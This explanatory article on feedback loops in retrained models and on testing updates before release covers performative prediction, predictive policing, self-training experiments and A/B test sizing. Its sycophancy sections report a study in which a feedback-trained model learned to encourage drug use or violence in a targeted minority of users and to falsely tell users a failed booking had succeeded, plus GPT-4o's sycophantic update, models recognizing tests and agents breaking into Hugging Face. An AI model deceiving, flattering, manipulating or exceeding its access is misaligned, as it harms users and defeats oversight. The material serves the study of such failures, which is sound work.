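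The objection is a good reason not to reverse every shift, but the insurer has to measure a shift before it can judge it. The assessors can give a reason for each of the 14 answers that switched from right to wrong. Suppose nine left out a time limit that decides the claim, and the other five only failed to cite a clause number. The head of claims accepts the first reason and rejects the second. If the two answers that switched to right were indeed right, the anchor set contains 16 − 2 + 9 = 23 errors, or 11.5%.

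The insurer then writes the requirement about time limits into the next version of the guideline and tells assessors to ignore missing clause numbers. It should also record that the 8% figure for spring was too low by the new guideline, so the rise to 14% is not good evidence that the assistant got worse. If assessors can't agree on which standard is right, the insurer can check which set of labels better matches the ombudsman's later decisions on those claims.

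## Finding and breaking loops in which a model shapes its own data

The assistant even influences which claims reach the ombudsman. Customers mostly dispute rejections, and staff may have rejected some of those claims on the assistant's advice. If the assistant wrongly tells staff to pay a certain kind of claim, no customer complains and the ombudsman never sees the mistake. A model trained on the ombudsman's decisions therefore learns partly from the effects of an earlier model, and collecting more decisions doesn't solve the problem.

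### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of these loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result from using that model. Each retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one helped to produce:

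θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of the average loss L(z; θ), for examples z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single point if

ε < γ/β.

ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The paper measures this difference by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. γ is the least curvature the loss can have. When the curvature is strong, a shift in the data moves the best parameters only a little.

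Retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the gap shrinks with each retraining, so all starting models converge to the same model.

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will watch a film. They would watch 10 minutes without any promotion, but the site promotes films with high predictions, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes of viewing. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining then gives

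next estimate = 10 + ε × last estimate.

| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

With ε = 0.5, the estimate approaches 20 from any starting point. With ε = 1.2, it would keep growing until it reached some outside limit, such as the length of the film. A negative ε means that a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there.

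A prediction can settle and still be wrong. When it settles at 20 minutes, people also watch for 20 minutes, so comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no error. But half of that viewing comes from the promotion. If the site used the figure to decide which films to commission, it would overrate this one by a factor of two.

A stable model may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, their formulas give a stable model that predicts heads with 75% probability, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. If a model predicts 83% instead, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower because the coin has become easier to predict. A team that searches for the model with the lowest error in use may therefore be rewarding models for influencing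 outcomes as well as for predicting them accurately.

### Which signals retraining favours

The condition above guarantees stability only when the model's influence is weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence. Hardt divides the outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part caused by the model's last prediction. In the video example, the stable signal is the 10 minutes. Hardt then adds a penalty on large predictions, a common technique known as regularization:

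next estimate = (10 + ε × last estimate) ÷ (1 + penalty).

For positive ε, the estimate settles whenever ε is below 1 + penalty. With ε = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, it settles at about 33. This is far from the true value of 10, but it can still be useful for comparing films.

Suppose a second film would keep people watching for only 5 minutes, but an early fluke gave it a prediction of 30 while the better film started at 0. Without the penalty, the worse film stays ahead forever. With the penalty, the better film overtakes it at the fifth retraining, and their predictions settle at 33 and 17, in the right order and the right ratio. Hardt gives an example in which clicks are 90% due to a platform's ranking and 10% due to quality, and argues that retraining will eventually settle on quality.

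This mathematical result depends on assumptions that a real site may not meet. Every film has to keep appearing in the data, and the site needs enough data to estimate each one well. The order can also be wrong if promotion helps some films more than others. If each predicted minute added 1.4 minutes for the worse film, that film would settle at 50 and stay ahead. Finally, a stable signal is independent of the model but may still be unfair. If viewers are consistently prejudiced against foreign-language films, retraining will favour that signal too.

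### Labels and clicks that depend on the model

An insurer's fraud investigators check only the claims that its fraud model scores highly, and the insurer records the rest as genuine. If the model misses a type of fraud, the next model trains on those fraudulent claims as examples of genuine ones.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop. In the simplest version, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The system picks the area at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and any crime the officer finds adds to that area's record. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% to the other. Sending patrols in proportion to crime would give the second area 52% of them, but in the long run the system sends them all there. This happens because the system counts recorded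 crimes without adjusting for how often the officer visited each area.

The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and past police records (609 for the first area and 379 for the second). The first area should have received 57% of patrols but ended up with 100%. Including crimes reported by residents, weighted equally with those found by officers, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The simulation assumed that residents report crime at its true rate in every area, so real reports might help less.

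People using a recommendation system click mostly on what it shows them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. When they trained each recommender once, similar users' choices temporarily became more alike than their tastes justified. When they retrained at each of 90 steps, this extra similarity kept growing under every recommender except one that chose at random, but users did not benefit correspondingly more. Users who benefited less also tended to make choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour.

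This finding and Hardt's more optimistic result can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Hardt asks whether a model eventually ranks items correctly when it has ample data on all of them. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, each user picks one item at a time from a list ordered by the model, so the model gets little data on items near the bottom.

People can also change their own data to get the result they want. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms before leaving hospital because high-risk patients receive extra care. The next model then trains on the exaggerated symptoms.

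### Treatment that changes the outcome

A medical prediction often leads to treatment, which changes the outcome that a later model learns from. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to those with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO these patients die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it.

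The opposite error occurs when treatment works. If a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A model retrained on these patients' records learns to rate similar patients as safe.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score of 30% is stable if doctors treat half of the patients with that score, because 30% of them then fall ill, as predicted. But the score understates their risk without treatment. If doctors treat five in six patients at a score of 50% and proportionally fewer at lower scores, successive retrainings would move the score from 50% to 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and it would eventually settle at 30%. This loop has the same form as the video example, with a negative ε.

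With a fixed cut-off, the score might never settle. Suppose 30% of claims of a certain kind lead to complaints when ordinary handlers take them, but only 10% do when senior handlers take them. The insurer gives senior handlers every claim with a predicted complaint risk above 20%. After retraining, the model predicts 10% for these claims, so they go back to ordinary handlers, complaints return to 30%, and the next model flags them again.

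### Training on a model's own outputs

A model can also supply the labels directly, as when the insurer's assistant writes the reasons in claim files that later become training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, tested this with photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which an average of 70% of the people were labelled "female". In each round they added 5,000 photographs, some labelled by people and the rest by the current model, and retrained the model on everything collected so far.

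The first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90% of the people in these photographs female. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 95% when the model had supplied half of the new labels, and to 97% when it had supplied 80%. The loop therefore added five to seven percentage points, but most of the exaggeration came from ordinary training.

The exaggeration arises because a model usually picks the likeliest label. If two-thirds of the women in a set of ambiguous hospital photographs are nurses, its best guess for each is "nurse", and it labels no doctors at all. A model that guessed "nurse" two-thirds of the time would preserve the proportions. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain conditions, the total exaggeration can't exceed

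(m + k)/m × δ,

where m is the number of new human labels per round, k is the number of new model labels, and δ is the most that a single training can exaggerate. If the model supplies 80% of the labels, the limit is 5δ, and if it supplies half, the limit is 2δ.

When δ is small, a loop can be almost harmless. In another experiment, half the images showed dogs, and the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points even though the model supplied 80% of new labels. Its accuracy improved by 1.6% over 90 rounds because it had more data, so a team watching only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

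For text, the size of the change depended on how the model chose words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences and then trained it on its own completions. The average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds when the model searched for the most probable text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it picked words at random according to their probabilities.

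### Nightly retraining in 127 runs

Kongsilp's experiments show how a loop develops over time. In each of 127 runs, some lasting a year, a small model attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed only an add-on to the model. Most runs used a simulated shop with 1,000 products, where the model had to find and buy what the user described. Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100 on a test of 50 other shopping tasks.

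The table gives average scores from several experiments. Simulated users reacted more realistically in the runs with a frozen judge than in the other runs.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
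| A frozen judge reading the user's reaction, third version | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| No training | 14 | Not tested |

Models that judged their own work improved at first, reaching an average of 55 by day 7, and then declined. After two weeks they were not reliably better than the untrained model. The gains did not return over a full year, and none of three alternative designs for the add-on prevented the decline. Failed attempts made up 17% to 47% of what these models learned from.

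The frozen judge was a separate small model that did not change during a run, so the model in training could not influence its standard. The second version of this judge classified politeness as approval. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night, when the model trained on one to three attempts in which the user had thanked it warmly and left without buying anything. The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that the judge counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%.

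Four of the five runs with the third version scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but had fallen to 9 to 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were failures, but these runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

The customer-service runs also used the third version of the judge. In these runs, 80% of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the model for. The judge interpreted the thanks accurately, but the customers couldn't see the result. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

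Training on true successes also lowered that model's overall result, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its successes came from airline tasks. It improved at airline tasks but got worse at telephone support, which it never practised, and may have got worse at retail tasks. A system that learns only from its successes can therefore narrow towards what it already does well, even if every label is correct.

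The share of failures among the lessons correlates with the final score at −0.81, but this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures. Leaving out the runs that used the true outcome weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a frozen judge, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those runs ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from anything.

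These results may not carry over to larger models or subtler tasks. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase. It bought something on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products it bought didn't match the requests any better. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and the self-judging models got second attempts, while the models trained on true outcomes did not.

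### Evidence from systems in use

All the experiments above simulated the loop, though some used real photographs or police records. Evidence from live systems is more limited and mostly shows that the conditions for a loop exist.

In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may act on the existing score, which complicates developing its successor. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google's researchers worried that their translation system would learn from its own translations on the web, so they began to watermark its output. Neither case shows how large the effect is.

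*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports on an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about patients likely to develop sepsis. The model's ranking score was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.47 without the predictions it made after doctors had begun planning treatment. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. This reliance could become a loop if the model's alerts prompted the tests and orders that a later version learned from.

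Most methods for updating clinical models also come from work on research databases, where no model was influencing treatment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a successful tool on live data may remove useful signals. It adds that the field still needs ways to distinguish a change in the patients from the effect of the tool.

### How a team can find a loop

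The insurer can start by listing where each training label comes from and asking whether a model's output could have changed it. A label from a laboratory test is usually safer than a reason a handler copied from the assistant. The team can then compare cases the model influenced with similar cases it didn't. If handlers reject 12% of fence claims when they consult the assistant and 5% when they don't, an assessor should read some claims from each group.

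A team can also estimate the strength of a loop by comparing successive retrainings. In the video example with ε = 0.5, the estimate rises by 10, then 5, then 2.5, so each change is ε times the previous one. Hardt proves that two updates are enough to recover ε, but only if nothing else has changed between them. With real data, a team would need several rounds to separate this pattern from noise. That takes years if the team retrains annually, whereas Cursor's five-hour cycle allows more than 30 rounds a week.

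Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a loop because the test data may come from it. Chaney and colleagues note that data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders. The team should also track proportions, such as the share of claims the assistant says to reject, and check a sample that no model has influenced.

A fall in accuracy after release is also ambiguous. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff follow a model's recommendations. If staff usually follow them and the predicted harm seldom happens, the model may be working.

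### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | Loop it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Labels or clicks only where the model looked | Some choices are worse than the model's |
| Untouched comparison group | Treatment changes the outcome | The group goes without the model's help |
| Weighting by logged probabilities | Labels or clicks only where the model looked | Noisier estimates |
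| Fresh independent labels | Training on the model's own outputs | Expert time |
| Frozen judge | A model that selects its own lessons | Few lessons, and a standard that ages |

**Random exploration.** Suppose an insurer's investigators can check 500 claims a month, and they spend 50 of those checks on claims picked at random from those the fraud model did not select. If 2% of these are fraudulent, they find one fraud a month. If one in five of the 50 model-selected claims they skip is fraudulent, they miss ten, so the insurer catches nine fewer frauds a month. In return, after a year it can estimate the fraud rate among unselected claims to within about one percentage point, and it has examples of fraud that the model would have missed. In medicine, choosing treatments at random needs much stronger justification.

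An untouched comparison group consists of people for whom nobody calculates a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the idea to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Women in the group would receive the best standard care without a score, and researchers would use their outcomes to update the model. Using women who had a score but no treatment is not enough, since doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

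Some women in the group will miss out on aspirin that a score would have prompted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without such a group can be less ethical than having one, because a biased update harms everyone who relies on the score. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the harm, while an error affecting everyone would do eight times as much. The argument is weaker when the score's benefit to each person is large and the need for an update is uncertain.

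The insurer's decision is easier. If it keeps 100 of its 1,000 monthly high-risk claims away from senior handlers, it should expect 20 extra complaints. It can stop the experiment once it has enough data to retrain the model.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. This measures the model's effect on patients, but it is expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also describe models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. Without trial data, these models rely on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

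**Weighting by logged probabilities** corrects for uneven observation, using the display probabilities in the insurer's feedback records or their equivalent. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but police spend 900 days in one and 100 in the other, and record one crime on 10% of days in each. They record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Dividing by the patrol probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 100 for each area, which removes the bias. But the second figure rests on only ten records, so two more recorded crimes would raise it by 20. Ensign and colleagues instead drop records from each area at the rate police visit it, which leaves nine records from each area and discards the other 82.

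In the Oakland simulation, dropping records brought patrols close to the right proportions. But both corrections account only for where officers went. If officers record more minor offences in one area than in the other, the records remain biased. Weighting also cannot recover anything about cases that had no chance of being selected, so it works only alongside some exploration. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting increased users' benefit and made their choices less alike.

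Fresh labels from people reduce the model's share of its own training data. Suppose the insurer adds 5,000 training examples and the assistant wrote 80% of the labels. Assessors would need 75 hours to replace 1,500 of the assistant's labels, which would bring its share down to half. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on exaggeration would then fall from 5δ to 2δ. But in their experiment on photographs, the same change reduced the final figure only from 97% to 95%, because the first model was already very biased. The insurer should check how much one round of training exaggerates before paying for more labels. It should also hide the assistant's answer from assessors until they have written their own, or their labels may not be independent.

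Keeping old data can slow the improvement from fresh labels. In Hardt's analysis of language models, if each new training set is 20% human text and 80% the latest model's output, the remaining error shrinks by a fifth each round. If the team also keeps all its earlier data, the error falls by only about 37% between rounds 10 and 100. This analysis assumes that training reproduces the data perfectly, without the exaggeration that Taori and Hashimoto measured.

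Freezing the judge stops a model from loosening the standard used to select its own training data. But a frozen judge can't supply knowledge that its sources lack, so one that reads claims handlers' reactions would still accept answers that only sound right. The insurer would do better to give the judge the policy text and have an assessor check some of the answers it accepts, especially in the first few rounds. When the policy changes, a frozen judge will keep applying the old rules until the insurer replaces the judge.

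## Testing an update before release

Training an assistant on users' ratings should improve its ratings, so better ratings are weak evidence of better answers. Suppose the insurer trains a new version to avoid thumbs-downs, and it learns to sound more certain. Staff now mark down 2% of wrong answers instead of 3%, but wrong answers rise by 25%, from 16,000 to 20,000 a month. Staff mark down 400 of these and, at the unchanged rate of 0.1%, 180 right answers. Total thumbs-downs fall by 13%, from 664 to 580, so a team that looked only at ratings would see an improvement.

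The insurer needs at least one measure that the training did not reward, such as an assessor's verdicts based on the policy. Enlarging the existing test would not help, because it would only make the same measurement more precise.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

An early experiment showed that training on approval can teach a model to encourage harm and deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings using KTO, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model gave safe advice at first but began encouraging them within a few rounds. In another setting, a booking tool failed without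 the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users open to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such behaviour is hard to see in an average, because if a model misbehaves in half of its conversations with 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about one bad one.

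Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. Scores often barely changed, and when 2% of users could be manipulated, they were no worse than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

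No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems, so the experiment is evidence of what this training can produce but not of how often such problems occur in products.

### Later evidence on approval and sycophancy

Later studies with real people support part of the concern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

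In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was far below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and it is unknown how the same users would have rated different answers.

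Other evidence suggests that human preferences are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three datasets of people's choices between answers. The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. Whether raters reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what the team asks them to judge.

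Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models learned from fixed, public datasets, so the result doesn't show what happens when a company trains on live ratings.

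These findings may be compatible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. The same method can therefore make one model more sycophantic and leave another unchanged.

A team therefore needs to test an update for sycophancy even if the update didn't use ratings. Even a new memory feature can make a model more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

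### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI described the update and its effects in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

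OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

Some expert testers said the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. Despite the testers' unease, the company launched the update because its metrics were good and users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

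On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, which tests it ran and why it launched the update, but it is less certain what caused the sycophancy. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the results, but its account includes no such comparison.

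OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If those standing instructions caused some of the flattery, the reward signal was less to blame.

### Whether OpenAI made the promised changes

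After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes run an opt-in trial before release, and announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are more informative than a score on prepared questions because they come from random samples of real responses.

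But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model trained to lower that score could learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether an independent grader produced the final results.

In May, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, included a new test for emotional reliance.

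OpenAI has also introduced evaluations that a model must pass before staff use it widely as a coding agent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added these while tightening security after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, so they are not evidence that a poor sycophancy score has ever stopped a launch. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much weight managers now give to a tester's unease.

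OpenAI still learns from users. The GPT-5 system card describes a component that chooses which model answers a question. This component is trained on users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relays a Wall Street Journal report that chief executive Sam Altman later called for "better use of user signals". Whether this would make the models more sycophantic, as Futurism suggested it might, depends on what else the company rewards and tests.

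### Checks before users see the update

The first check, a regression test, takes the least effort. It runs the new version on questions that earlier versions got wrong, to make sure that old faults haven't returned. The insurer can build its set of questions from confirmed complaints, including those about the burst pipe and the locked shed. It should add questions that the old version got right, and run each question several times because the same question can get different answers.

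These tests miss faults that nobody has reported, and they are unfair to the old version if the team uses them to compare it with the new one. Suppose two versions each get 8% of all questions wrong, but not the same 8%. On a set made only of the old version's mistakes, the new one will look much better. OpenAI similarly warns that its older models do worse on tests of attempts to bypass safety rules partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

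Next come behaviour tests, which check how the assistant treats people as well as whether it knows the policy. The insurer's engineers can ask the same question in several ways:

- "Is a burst pipe covered if the house was empty for 40 days?"
- "I've told the customer it's covered. That's right, isn't it?"
- "My manager says you're wrong about the 30-day limit."

The assistant should give the same ruling each time. It should also accept a correction when the handler is right, so the set needs some cases where the assistant's first answer is wrong. Otherwise, an assistant that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues used a test of how often models abandon a correct answer under pressure, and the final versions of their three small models scored between 43% and 68%.

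Passing every test case doesn't prove that the problem is gone. An assistant that passes 300 independent cases could still fail on about 1% of questions of that kind. Prepared questions may also lack the cues that trigger the behaviour, as they did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The team should therefore read conversations of the kind the training rewarded, including answers with a thumbs-up, and compare results for different groups of users. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, a limitation OpenAI mentions in its Astra card. Teams also can't write tests for specific habits they haven't anticipated, such as frequent mentions of goblins.

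In a blind expert comparison, assessors read the old and new versions' answers to the same question in random order, without knowing which is which. They first mark each answer right or wrong and then add any other concern. The second step lets them record that a version feels off, even if they can't yet explain why. The team should decide before the test what it will do about such comments, and someone must have the authority to delay the release.

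Experts can miss problems that develop over a long conversation or depend on trust built over weeks. They also read more carefully than a busy handler, so they may notice an error that she would miss and act on.

Engineers can then run the new version in a shadow trial, where it answers live questions but users don't see its answers. This tests it on misspelled, incomplete or unusual questions, which prepared tests may not contain. The insurer's assistant gets about 6,700 questions on an average day. Its engineers can measure how often the new version is slow, refuses to answer or gives a different ruling from the current version, and pass a sample of the differences to an assessor.

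A shadow trial can't measure how people react to the new version. If a handler asks a follow-up question, she is responding to the old version's answer, so the new version's conversation is no longer realistic after the first turn. The engineers must also prevent the new version from sending letters or changing records. If another company runs the model, the engineers need to check that they may send customers' questions to that company.

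### How large an A/B test has to be

An A/B test is the first check in which the new version affects people's work. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the insurer's staff rate so few answers that small improvements take a very long time to detect.

At present, 664 of 200,000 answers get a thumbs-down, a rate of 0.332%. Suppose the insurer wants to detect a 10% relative fall, to 0.299%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of answers needed in each arm, meaning each version's share of the test, is approximately

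n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The rates differ by only 0.033 percentage points, and the formula divides by the square of that difference, so n is about 448,000. Two arms need about 896,000 answers, which would take all the assistant's traffic for four and a half months.

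Larger changes need far fewer answers.

| Change in the thumbs-down rate | Answers per arm | Time using all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 448,000 | 4.5 months |
| Falls by 25% | 66,000 | 20 days |
| Rises by 50% | 23,500 | 1 week |
| Doubles | 7,100 | 2 days |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every answer as independent. The insurer should assign each handler to one version, so that the assistant doesn't change from question to question. But then a few heavy users can distort the result. If the two handlers who sent 200 of the month's thumbs-downs are assigned the same version and everyone else's complaints split evenly, that version gets 432 complaints and the other gets 232, although the two are equally good. The cap on complaints per person reduces this problem. The insurer should also calculate its margin of error from differences between people,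 not between answers.

A company with billions of answers could detect a 10% fall in complaints within hours and still not know whether the answers had improved. Meta measured a clear rise in heart reactions in a live test, while its separate helpfulness scores fell.

### What a small operator can do instead

The insurer needs to know whether an update fixed the intended problem and whether anything important got worse. It doesn't have to prove that the update is slightly better in every respect.

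A focused test can answer the first question with few cases. The old assistant got 12 of 40 questions about "or" clauses wrong. If the retrained version corrects ten of those and makes no new mistakes, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about once in 500 tests. The test must use questions that played no part in the training data or the engineers' adjustments.

For the second question, the insurer can run 600 randomly chosen past questions through both versions. An engineer, or a language model that the team has checked, picks out the pairs of answers with different rulings. If the rulings are the same, both are right or both are wrong, so those pairs don't affect the comparison. Suppose 120 pairs differ. At six minutes a pair, the senior assessor can read them in 12 hours, about half of her monthly time for checks.

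Suppose she finds that the new version corrected 30 answers and broke 12, lowering the error rate by three percentage points. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in a hundred tests. She should also read the 12 broken answers individually, because one might reveal a fault serious enough to stop the release. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like this one, but it could easily miss a much smaller one.

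The insurer can still run a short A/B test to look for serious harm. Two days of traffic might be enough to show that complaints have doubled, but a week or more would be safer because the work varies from day to day. If complaints don't rise, the insurer has ruled out some obvious failures, but it hasn't shown that the answers are right.

Signals that occur more often give faster results. If staff rephrase their question after 10% of answers, detecting a fall to 9% takes about 13,500 answers per arm, or four days in total. But an assistant could also reduce rephrasing by sounding so certain that staff don't ask again.

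*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that must choose which messages to send users long before it knows whether they led to a sale. In a simulation, a quick signal had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across individual users. Yet ranking the messages by that signal put them in exactly the wrong order, and choosing by it produced half as many successes as choosing at random. The insurer should therefore check whether past versions that caused less rephrasing also made fewer errors in its audits. With only a few versions to compare, this check may be inconclusive. Thumbtack's real system had five messages, too few to tell whether those that scored higher on the signal also had better outcomes.

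### Staged release and rollback

If the results are good enough, the insurer can release the new version to one office, then to a quarter of its staff, and then to everyone. It should write down beforehand what would make it stop the release, such as complaints doubling or the assistant revealing another customer's details even once. OpenAI first restricted deployment of Astra models before making them more widely available to its own staff as coding agents.

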